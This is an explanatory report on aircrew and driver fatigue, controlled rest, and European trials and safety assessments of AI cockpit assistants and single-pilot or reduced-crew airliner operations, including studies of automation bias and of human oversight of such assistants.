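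European rules forbid crew members from working when fatigue could endanger a flight, and require a non-punitive process for commander's discretion, but pilots may still expect to be punished informally. EASA's 2026 report on working conditions and safety found that pay, contract renewals and insecure employment could influence whether people reported fatigue or declared themselves unfit, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*. The report drew on academic research, incident reports, information from airlines and surveys of workers. The ETF, a transport workers' federation, shared the worker survey with its member unions, according to its *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026). The survey may have a similar selection problem to the ECA's, though the report's other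 sources do not depend on who answered it.

In February 2026, EASA also proposed new duty limits in Opinion 02/2026. The proposal covers air taxis, air ambulance aeroplanes and single-pilot commercial flights, according to EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management*. These operations currently follow a mix of older European rules and national provisions. The opinion would make the rules more consistent, but it does not address the complaints in the ECA survey about large passenger airlines.

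### Controlled rest

Even a well-designed schedule can leave a pilot unexpectedly tired. Controlled rest is a short nap that one pilot takes in the cockpit seat while the other flies. European guidance limits the rest to about 45 minutes, so the pilot doesn't go too far into deep sleep, and then allows 20 minutes to recover from sleep inertia before the pilot takes control. The crew must also have a way to make sure the other pilot stays awake, such as regular calls from the cabin.

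The United States does not authorise these naps. When the FAA adopted its current duty rules, it said it needed more evidence before allowing controlled rest, according to Leff. On long flights with extra pilots, American crews can take turns sleeping away from the controls, but a two-pilot crew has no one to replace a pilot who leaves to sleep.

More evidence now suggests that the naps help. Leff cites a 2024 field study in which pilots who took controlled rest performed better on a reaction-time test before descent. Sallinen and colleagues also concluded in their 2025 report that controlled rest could make high fatigue less likely during critical phases of overnight long-haul flights, though it might not eliminate it. In ordinary operations, pilots usually decide for themselves when to nap, so those who nap may differ from those who don't in how tired they are or in the type of flight.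 These studies are therefore better evidence that naps can reduce sleepiness than of how much they help.

Reaction-time tests are also an imperfect measure. In the European study, tests that pilots took unsupervised did not detect differences in the timing or length of duties, even though sleepiness ratings did. So although a better score after a nap is encouraging, an unchanged score would not have proved that the nap was useless.

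European guidance treats controlled rest as a response to unexpected fatigue, but crews appear to use it more routinely. In Sallinen and colleagues' 2017–2018 data, pilots napped on 31% of night duties longer than ten hours, compared with 11% of shorter ones. None of these flights had an extra pilot. The researchers suggest that airlines consider planning such naps in advance. Airlines would then be acknowledging how tiring these flights are, but they could also more easily schedule duties that crews can't complete without sleeping.

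A nap also leaves only one pilot monitoring the automation. The wake-up calls matter because nobody is watching if that pilot becomes drowsy too. Proposals for one-pilot cruise would extend this arrangement by letting one pilot rest for much longer while the other flies alone.

### How many fatal road crashes involve drowsiness?

For drivers, the best-known figures come from crashes. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2024 that 17.6% of fatal crashes in the United States from 2017 to 2021 involved a drowsy driver. About 30,000 people died in those crashes, or roughly 6,000 a year. NHTSA's official count, based on police reports, is much lower, at 633 deaths in drowsy-driving crashes in 2023, or about 1.5% of all road deaths.

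Police miss drowsiness because it leaves little evidence. No equivalent of a breath test exists for sleepiness, and a crash can wake even a very tired driver. Surviving drivers may not remember falling asleep, or may not want to admit it. An officer may suspect sleep when a car drifts off a straight road at 4 am without braking, but distraction or illness can cause the same thing.

Tefft's estimate corrects for some of this missing information. In many crashes, investigators could not determine whether the driver was drowsy. Tefft estimated the likelihood of drowsiness in these crashes from similar ones in which the driver's state was known. This is more reasonable than counting every unknown driver as alert, but it assumes that drowsiness was as common in the unknown cases as in similar known ones. If investigators recognise drowsiness more easily in some kinds of crash than in others, the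 estimate could be too high or too low.

Video of drivers provides a partial check on these estimates. In a 2018 study for the same foundation, researchers used video of drivers' faces from the minutes before crashes to measure how much of the time their eyes were closed. They found drowsiness in about 9% of all crashes and 11% of the more serious ones. These figures cover far fewer deaths than Tefft's and can't be compared directly, but they also suggest that police reports miss most drowsy drivers. None of the estimates shows whether automation made the drivers sleepier, because they don't separate out crashes in which assistance systems were switched on.

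Private motorists can legally drive for as long as they like. Truck drivers face limits similar in form to those for pilots:

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Daily driving | 11 hours, within 14 hours of starting work | 9 hours, or 10 twice a week |
| Break | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving |
| Daily rest | 10 hours | 11 hours, with some reductions allowed |
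| Longer periods | 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | 56 hours of driving in a week, 90 in two weeks |

The driving limits in both places are the same at 3 am as at 3 pm, although a separate European rule generally limits total work to ten hours in 24 when it includes night work. If the body clock affects truckers as strongly as it affects aircrew, a limit on driving hours will help overnight drivers least.

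It is hard to say whether truck drivers are more tired than pilots, because researchers have measured fatigue at different times in the two jobs. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of 28 studies, found that they usually asked pilots just before descent, but asked truck drivers three times a day or at the beginning and end of a shift. An average over a truck driver's whole day could hide a dangerous hour before dawn.

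American rules count all time at the controls of a truck in operation as driving time, so an hour supervising automated steering uses up as much of a trucker's daily driving limit as an hour of driving by hand.

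## Trials of AI assistants in the cockpit

When one pilot naps, the other has nobody to share the radio work or question a poor decision. Several European projects are developing AI assistants that could do some of the missing pilot's work. The assistants are intended for extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests, and for single-pilot operations, with only one pilot on board. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic, names three obstacles to flying airliners with a single pilot: the workload at the busiest moments, the loss of the second pilot's checks, and the need to detect and respond to a pilot's incapacity.

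| Function | How an assistant does it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and checklist work | Follows air traffic control instructions, searches manuals | On trial |
| Planning a diversion | Compares airports and may recommend one | On trial |
| Cross-checking the pilot | Compares the flight, or the pilot's gaze, with what it expects | On trial |
| Detecting drowsiness or incapacity | Monitors the pilot's state | On trial |
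| Emergency landing | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands | Certified on some small aircraft, on trial for airliners |

### What the assistants do

According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025), AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, tracks the pilot's radio exchanges with controllers during taxi and take-off and helps the pilot follow their instructions. This is normally part of the pilot monitoring's job.

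Stanford engineers have built a tablet assistant for checklists that uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a warning light comes on and the pilot asks about it, the software searches the aircraft's manuals, and a language model writes an answer from the relevant passages within seconds. The search makes invented answers less likely but still possible. Hickman (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet through two emergency scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team had not published results by January 2026. Another prototype, *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), adjusts a language model's guidance to the pilot's measured brain activity.

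A diversion assistant gathers the weather, runway details, flying time and remaining fuel for each nearby airport. Some versions only flag possible problems, while others rank the airports and recommend one. FOR-DEC AI, by the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, takes its name from a routine that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Kairós says the assistant organises information and compares options but leaves the decision to the pilot.

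Cross-checking is harder, because the assistant has to determine whether the pilot is making a mistake. One approach is to limit cross-checking to a situation with clear rules. Airlines require crews to break off an approach if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground, but crews often continue. The European project SafeTeam tested an assistant for this situation with several airline pilots in a simulator and reported that the pilots complied better with the rule.

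Air-Guardian, which researchers at MIT presented in 2023, is a neural network that can steer an aircraft from camera images. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking, and the program compares this with the parts of each image that most affect its own steering. The pilot stays in control unless the two patterns differ too much, in which case the program intervenes. The researchers tested it on a simulated aeroplane and a real quadrotor drone, and found it most useful when the pilot was distracted by too much information.

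The pilot may have seen something the network missed, so a mismatch does not show which of them is right. A match isn't proof of safety either, since the drivers who hit a stationary car on Volvo's test track were looking straight at it.

The review *Digital Assistant in Aviation* describes COGPIT, a 2003 project that proposed an assistant that would track a pilot's mental state and adjust how much it did by itself. Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, calls the second pilot an imperfect safety net against a sudden decline in the other's abilities, so even today's two-pilot crews might benefit from monitoring. But current detectors concentrate on drowsiness, sleep and "obvious" incapacitation, and a confused pilot who is sitting upright with their eyes open is harder to detect.

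### Emergency landing systems

Airliners have been able to land automatically in fog since the 1960s, but the crew still choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the wheels and flaps. Garmin Autoland does all of this by itself. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. Autoland uses conventional software, not machine learning.

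Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the cabin had lost pressure and both pilots had put on oxygen masks. Autoland then started automatically because of the low cabin pressure. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they let it continue because of cloud, ice and mountainous terrain. The event is good evidence that the landing function works outside tests, but it shows little about how well the system recognises an incapacitated pilot, because neither pilot was.

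In 2023 Airbus's research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, tested something similar on a much larger aircraft, an A350-1000. The project, called DragonFly, included automated emergency diversions and automatic landings. Its later Optimate project works on automated taxiing and began with sensors on an electric truck. Neither is a certified product. Another European project, RESPONSE, is developing a way to detect pilot incapacitation and return an airliner safely to the ground, but CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its target as only the second of nine technology readiness levels.

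### DARWIN and JARVIS

DARWIN, a European project led by Honeywell, combines several of these functions. Its digital co-pilot monitors the pilot's state, predicts how busy the next part of the flight will be and shares tasks between the pilot and the automation. The project reported in CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN* that these components had reached the fourth readiness level, "technology validated in lab", by the end of 2024.

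The team said it could already predict task load along a route with high accuracy but still needed to study the effects of multitasking and of switching between unrelated tasks. This is a serious gap, because a pilot dealing with an engine fault, bad weather and a controller at once would especially need the help.

In the May 2025 flight trials, four test pilots made four flights in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft, near Gorizia in Italy. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes how they acted out emergencies. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the digital co-pilot gave escalating alerts and took over some tasks. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started its emergency landing procedure. It could also suggest a diversion or contact air traffic control when the pilots simulated a passenger's illness.

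These flights tested whether the functions work together in a real aircraft. Acting drowsy is a reasonable way to do that safely, but the trials can't show how early the monitor would detect a pilot actually falling asleep, or how often it would falsely alert one who is looking down at a chart.

A separate simulator study in June and July 2025 involved 19 commercial pilots. They used DARWIN's "teaming display", which lists the current tasks and who should do them. Each pilot faced four flight situations with and without the display. DLR (2025), which developed the display and also ran the study, compared two versions:

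| | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in who does a task | The pilot must agree to them | The system makes them automatically |
| Decisions | The pilot chooses from several options | The pilot accepts or rejects one recommendation |

DLR recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and situation awareness, but its announcement did not name the workload scale. DLR reported only that the display "can support" work in a single-pilot cockpit. The comparison between the two versions could be the most useful result, because earlier laboratory experiments suggest that people recover worse from failures when the automation also chooses what to do.

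DLR's *DARWIN*, a project summary from the consortium, goes further and states that the flight trials confirm that the system can reduce workload, but it gives no figures. In February 2026, CORDIS listed a validation plan among the project's public documents, but no report of the results. Even with figures, trials in which four test pilots acted out scenarios would be weak evidence that the system reduces workload.

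The JARVIS project, led by Collins Aerospace, is developing AIR-DA and assistants for controllers and airports. DLR tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in the same simulator in autumn 2025. Each pilot flew three situations with the assistant and three without it, to test its help with radio instructions, cruise decisions and landing preparation. The researchers again recorded gaze, decisions, workload and situation awareness, and they asked about trust. They were still analysing the data in November 2025. CORDIS now lists a validation report for each of the project's three assistants.

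An earlier DLR project tested two other replacements for a colleague, a Virtual Co-Pilot and a Remote Co-Pilot. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports that 14 airline pilots tried both in demanding simulated situations, and that DLR researchers saw "great potential" for reducing workload. These announcements support little more than a claim of potential.

### Do pilots catch the assistant's mistakes?

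Pilots may find an assistant's rare errors harder to notice when it is usually right, as in the experiments on automation bias. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots worked alone in an Airbus A320 simulator, with a diversion tool on a tablet beside them.

In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The tool's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for the other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered only the information in its table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

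| What the tool provided | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Warnings about possible problems, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings before the emergency, recommendations during it | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Pilots with recommendations alone were six times as likely to make the mistake, but with eight people per group, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 39. The two pilots in that group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked through the problem themselves.

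The tool's warnings could mislead pilots even when it made no recommendation. It highlighted slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Many pilots knew the runways were usable but found the red hard to ignore, and some looked more favourably on Hanover because of it.

The mistake would probably have caused delays more often than deaths. Controllers might well have warned the crew that Hanover was filling up, and a second pilot might have thought of it. The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, but that matters little for studying how pilots respond to advice.

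After an engine failure in the first scenario, pilots with AI support chose an airport about 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than pilots given only information. In the Hamburg scenario, the AI made no reliable difference to how quickly pilots decided. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was putting scattered information in one place, which the version without AI also did.

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study*, found more dramatic effects with 23 volunteers, most of them not airline pilots. The volunteers flew a simulated light aircraft from Telluride, a high mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. One group could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot with access to a search tool for aviation manuals. The other had LISA, an assistant that monitored the flight and gave short, unprompted warnings based on past accidents.

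In the first scenario, the engine ran at 2,500 revolutions per minute during take-off, below the minimum of 2,650, and the only safe response was to stop. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, the engine worked normally, but the pilots had to choose the right runway and climb out between mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36% of those with the chatbot. The researchers attribute two crashes directly to the chatbot's errors.

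The comparison favoured LISA, because LISA drew on accident reports and the scenarios recreated accidents. Nobody flew without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot left pilots worse off overall than no help. Claude 3 Opus is a 2024 model, and current models are far more capable. But a better model would not have fixed the problem in the first scenario if it still had to wait for a question, because a pilot who has not noticed the low engine speed has no reason to ask about it.

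*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of a DLR advisory system and found that greater transparency didn't necessarily raise pilots' trust overall, but helped them assess whether their trust was appropriate. The information pilots want may be fairly simple. In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered exactly what the tool took into account, whereas only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. But the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover had been told that the tool might leave things out, so such information isn't always enough.

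### Workload, fatigue and safety

The trials provide very different amounts of evidence for the claims that AI assistants lower workload, reduce fatigue and make flying safer. These claims are separate, though developers often present lower workload as if it implied the other two.

| Trial | Pilots | Workload at the time | Fatigue over a duty | Evidence related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN flights | 4 | Reported lower, without figures | No | Functions worked in acted emergencies |
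| DARWIN display | 19 | Recorded, no figures in the first results | No | Attention and decisions |
| JARVIS simulator study | 21 | Recorded, under analysis in November 2025 | No | Attention and decisions |
| Stanford and US Air Force | 24 | Recorded, unpublished in January 2026 | No | Diagnosis of failures |
| Diversion tool | 32 | No | No | Choice of airport |
| LISA and the chatbot | 23 | No | No | Simulated crashes |

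None of these teams measured fatigue over a duty period. Lower workload doesn't make up for lost sleep, so an assistant could reduce sleep-related fatigue only by making it safe for one pilot to sleep. The pilot left at the controls might be just as tired as before.

Researchers could test whether the assistant affects fatigue by randomly assigning it to some night duties and asking pilots before descent how sleepy they are. In the large European field study, fatigue was high on 34% of night duties. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 24%, researchers would need about 320 duties with the assistant and 320 without it, or more if the same pilots flew many of them. Airlines operate far more night flights than even a study this large would need.

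Safety is harder to measure because accidents are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant keeps the accident rate below one per million flights would take about three million flights without an accident. Researchers therefore have to rely on simulated crashes, missed faults and poor decisions, which are more informative than workload ratings. In the Hamburg scenario, for example, a pilot could have found the recommendation very helpful and still flown to the wrong airport.

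### EASA's levels of AI

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority they leave to the human. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning used six grades:

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the human supervises | Partial |
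| 3A | Decides and acts, alerting the human if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The diversion tool's warnings would probably count as Level 1A and its recommendations as Level 1B. DARWIN aims for Level 2. Garmin Autoland can fly and land an aircraft without human help, but it has no grade because it is conventional automation.

According to the 2024 paper, developers should support human oversight by defining who does what, giving pilots explanations they can understand in the time available, and assessing whether the system could erode pilots' skills. At Level 2B, the human must be able to monitor the AI and override it. Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such systems. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must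 take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing aviation rules.

EASA is still developing these rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper to Level 3, which it calls advanced automation.

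The grades share a weakness with the SAE's levels for cars, because both describe only a person's formal authority. All eight pilots who received only recommendations in the Hamburg scenario had full authority, but six of them still chose Hanover without considering the traffic. To find out whether oversight works, a regulator would have to require tests in which the assistant is wrong.

### Developers and pilots' unions

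The DARWIN consortium expects more air traffic and a possible shortage of pilots. Its *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing collaboratioN* promises at least the same safety as today's full crews, with the same workload or less, and sets out a path to 2040 from small aircraft towards large airliners. Pilots' unions suspect that the main purpose is to save money. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA argues that "safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience". IFALPA was responding to a study for EASA, which found that cruising with one pilot could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two. The unions also have an interest, since smaller crews would mean fewer jobs for their members.

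JARVIS's objectives, as CORDIS records them, include making reduced-crew and single-pilot operations possible, and such operations replace a human. The project's coordinator, Stefano Riverso of Collins Aerospace, nevertheless says in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* that "our digital assistants don't replace humans, but collaborate with them". That description may be fair for AIR-DA in a two-pilot cockpit.

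The unions' case is strongest on cross-checking. They argue that two pilots catch each other's errors and can handle situations nobody planned for. A pilot who approves an assistant's recommendation is not an independent check on it. If the assistant is wrong in 10% of diversions and pilots make the same mistake one time in eight on their own, about 1.3% of diversions will go wrong in that way. If they accept the bad recommendation six times in eight, 7.5% will. These rates come from one small experiment, and human copilots also influence each other, but adding an assistant doesn't guarantee a second opinion. Developers can reply that LISA caught errors without being asked, and that software doesn't get bored or tired.

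The developers have a better argument about pilot incapacity, at least for small aircraft. If the only pilot of a light aircraft collapses, the alternative to an automatic landing may be a passenger who can't fly. An airliner today has another trained pilot on board, so an emergency landing system would have to meet a much higher standard to justify removing that pilot.

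## Europe's safety assessment of airliners flown by one pilot

In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly while the other slept, perhaps in a rest area outside the cockpit. Each rest period would last two to two and a half hours, much longer than a controlled rest. Single-pilot operations would go further, with no second pilot on board to wake.

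The European Union requires two pilots on commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. After manufacturers approached EASA about changing this rule, the agency commissioned a safety assessment led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, which published its main findings in June 2025.

### The case for eMCO

Under eMCO, two pilots could fly some long routes that now need extra crew, which would save money. Longer rest could also make flying safer. An earlier study by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found that sleep during long flights keeps pilots alert and that longer sleep works better, although this benefit must be weighed against the risk of sleep inertia.

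These two benefits compete. If duty limits stay as they are, pilots get more rest, but airlines still need extra pilots on the longest flights. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that the limits would not change and therefore expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new systems and training. If regulators instead allow longer duties in return for the extra sleep, airlines save money, but the longer duties offset some of the benefit of that sleep.

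### The test of equivalent safety

NLR and its partners started with about 25 situations that a crew may face in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire or an unruly passenger. For each one, they compared what two pilots do now with what one pilot could do alone. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of about 6,300 pilots and two simulator experiments.

The researchers assessed whether eMCO would offer an "equivalent level of safety" to today's two-pilot flying, in which pilots occasionally take controlled rest. For example, where a second pilot normally catches errors, some system or procedure would have to catch them equally well. The researchers did not estimate accident rates. According to EASA's summary, they concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits and within the limits of the research.

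### A failure in mid-cruise

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator for a flight from Munich to San Francisco. In one scenario, the aircraft lost both hydraulic systems, which help move the flight controls, and had to rely on electrical backups.

| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft entered North Atlantic airspace. The captain had left to rest, and the other pilot was alone. |
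| 10 | One hydraulic system overheated. The lone pilot followed the checklist on the screen, switched off the pumps and called the captain back. |
| 12–17 | The captain sat down, and the second hydraulic system began to fail. A warning told the crew to land as soon as possible. |
| Until 25–28 | The lone pilot worked through another checklist. To allow for sleep inertia, the captain could watch and listen but not act or help to decide. |
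| After 25–28 | The captain could rejoin the work and help choose an airport. |

All nine crews completed the checklists and chose somewhere to land, at which point the experiment ended. The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9 out of 10, but the ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One of these pilots accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because another alarm sounded.

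Waiting for the captain to recover also reduced the options for landing. The second failure came shortly after the point where Scotland and Iceland were equally far away in flying time. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland while waiting, which took the aircraft farther from Britain, where there were more airports to choose from. At a typical cruising speed of 900 km/h, an airliner covers 225 km in 15 minutes.

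Six of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule by starting calculations or joining in the decision. They had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they were wide awake. A captain woken from sleep might feel the same pressure to help but be less able to. Some pilots also said the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

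### Five obstacles

**Detecting incapacity.** Two pilots watch each other without special effort. In a 1971 study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No sensor can yet detect incapacity as reliably. Eye-tracking cameras may not work well in all conditions, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes that record their heart or brain activity. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long stretches of the cruise.

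Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If a pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next check would come 7.5 minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in the 1971 study. A flight attendant might also miss mild confusion, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Sudden medical collapse is very rare, but milder problems seem to be much more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 rest periods of two and a half hours. The figure is rough because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably include cases of severe tiredness.

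**Fatigue and drowsiness.** A pilot flying alone has little to do and nobody to talk to. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) studied five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 am after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the simulated flight began at 6 am. Four of the five pilots flying alone gave sleepiness ratings of 7 or more, and several believed they had had microsleeps. Some avoided moving around or calling the cabin so as not to wake the colleague sleeping in the next seat.

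This experiment can't show how much of the sleepiness came from being alone, because it had no comparison flights with both pilots awake throughout and the experimenters did not allow coffee or snacks. According to Zon and Roelen, the project's literature review, *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024), found no solid evidence on how being alone in a cockpit for long periods affects pilots.

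Sleep inertia may impair a woken pilot for up to 35 minutes. In three of the A320 crews, the resting pilot had to get up early because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire about four minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the other pilot in that crew had to do both jobs.

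This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers recorded the sleep of only two of the woken pilots, who had slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from light sleep. Pilots also respond to an engine fire with a well-practised checklist, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. It might do more harm to a decision about where to divert.

Sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen assume that an eMCO aircraft would descend automatically, but they could not show that a groggy pilot would get the mask on in time.

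**Loss of cross-checks.** In the A350 study's other scenario, a passenger became seriously ill. One pilot flying alone headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport, and realised the mistake only when explaining the plan to the captain. In 8 of the 18 runs across both scenarios, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. Crews later changed four of those choices.

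The new choice wasn't always clearly better. After the hydraulic failure, two crews switched to London, which added about an hour of flying. They had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which still worked. They may have wanted a larger safety margin, but the researchers could not rule out a mistake. If it was a mistake, having two pilots did not prevent it.

**Physiological needs.** Healthy pilots go just over two hours between toilet visits on average, but a pilot alone at the controls would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand control to a colleague who had just woken up. Some pilots in the A320 study thought needing the toilet might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

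All five problems are harder to manage if the lone pilot hesitates to ask for help. When the passenger became ill, five of the nine lone pilots called the captain only after a doctor had asked for an immediate landing. Pilots told Niedermeier and Buch that first officers might be reluctant to wake a captain without a good reason. They also worried that if airlines used eMCO to schedule longer flights, ending a rest period early could leave the crew unable to reach their destination within their duty limits. A pilot would then have a strong reason not to call.

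### Not demonstrated safe, but not shown unsafe

The researchers did not show that eMCO would cause more accidents. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems they planned to install, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. The simulators had ordinary cockpits, and only 14 crews took part.

Zon and Roelen's test was also stricter than the proposal's promise, because they looked for equivalent safety in each situation rather than overall. In principle, eMCO could make the cruise slightly more dangerous but landing safer, because both pilots would have slept. The researchers could not tell whether pilots would be less tired overall. In the A320 study, the two pilots who completed the full rest period slept for an average of 99 minutes, but only one was noticeably less tired afterwards than the colleague who had stayed awake.

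Even so, regulators have good reason to leave the burden of proof with the manufacturers. Two-pilot crews have a long safety record, and eMCO would replace some of their protection with systems that nobody has shown to be as good.

### Flying with only one pilot on board

Regulators already certify some small aircraft for a single pilot, including business jets such as the Pilatus PC-24. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, explain that this does not justify certifying airliners for one pilot. Regulators accept more risk in small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

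American accident data from the 1980s show that a second pilot can keep a flight safe when the other is incapacitated. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. These figures apply more directly to single-pilot operations than to eMCO, because eMCO would keep a second pilot on board who could be woken.

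An airliner flown by one pilot would need a person or system to back up that pilot. A flight attendant trained as a backup would need regular practice to stay proficient. Having a pilot on the ground watch one flight continuously would save no labour. A ground pilot who supervised several flights would need a secure and reliable data link, and might have to go from boredom to an emergency in seconds. If the only pilot on board collapsed near the ground, automation would have to take over almost immediately. The aircraft would therefore need to be able to fly itself, and the pilot would mainly monitor it.

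### The industry's response and the smart cockpit

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise seven design aims for eMCO that Airbus listed in 2022. The aims include managing incapacity and drowsiness, reducing the risk of error, and allowing a safe toilet break on long flights. Sleep inertia is not on the list, but another aim is to make aircraft more resilient in abnormal events, which could give a woken pilot more time to recover.

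Pilots' associations have been critical. Two of them, the ECA and IFALPA, joined the project's consultation group along with Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. Ferraiuolo's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025) describes growing attention from unions and professional associations, and notes that in 2023 EASA asked the project to stop updating and promoting its website. Fischer and colleagues needed ten months to recruit their five crews, and suggest that eMCO's political sensitivity may have been one reason.

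The trade press treated the findings as a setback. Dubois called them a "change of heart" by EASA in *Daily Memo*, and Gilbert reported a pause in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. EASA says it expected the result because it had already made clear that cockpits would need to change. Its January 2025 aviation safety plan put new cockpit technology first, several months before NLR published its final report.

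EASA calls its longer-term goal the "smart cockpit". It would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacity and help prevent security threats. EASA wants airlines to use it with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if experience shows that the technology makes flying safer.

With this order, airlines could measure both false alarms and missed cases without relying on the monitor. If it wrongly reports that a pilot is unconscious, the other pilot can see the mistake, and if it misses a drowsy pilot, the other may notice. But sudden collapse occurs less than once in a million flight hours, so even four million hours of flying would provide a few cases at most. Flights with two pilots awake also can't show how sleepy one becomes when left alone for two hours. One pilot in the A350 study suggested that airlines eventually try eMCO in a limited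 area first, such as the North Atlantic tracks, where controllers can send instructions as text and all the pilots are professionals.

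## Observation of drivers using partial automation on public roads

Regulators have not yet allowed one pilot to fly an airliner alone during cruise, but millions of drivers already supervise partly automated cars by themselves. Researchers can record some of these drivers on ordinary trips, where they face real danger and rarely expect the automation to fail, unlike most people in a simulator.

### How naturalistic studies work

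In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit a car with cameras and recorders and let someone drive it as usual for weeks or months. The cameras typically film the driver's face and hands, the dashboard and the road. A recorder connected to the car's internal network logs the speed and whether the automation is on. Staff then label from the video where the driver is looking, where their hands are and what else they are doing. Eye trackers could do some of this work, but Morando, Victor and Dozza note in *A reference model for driver attention in automation* that technical limits long prevented researchers from using unobtrusive ones in everyday driving.

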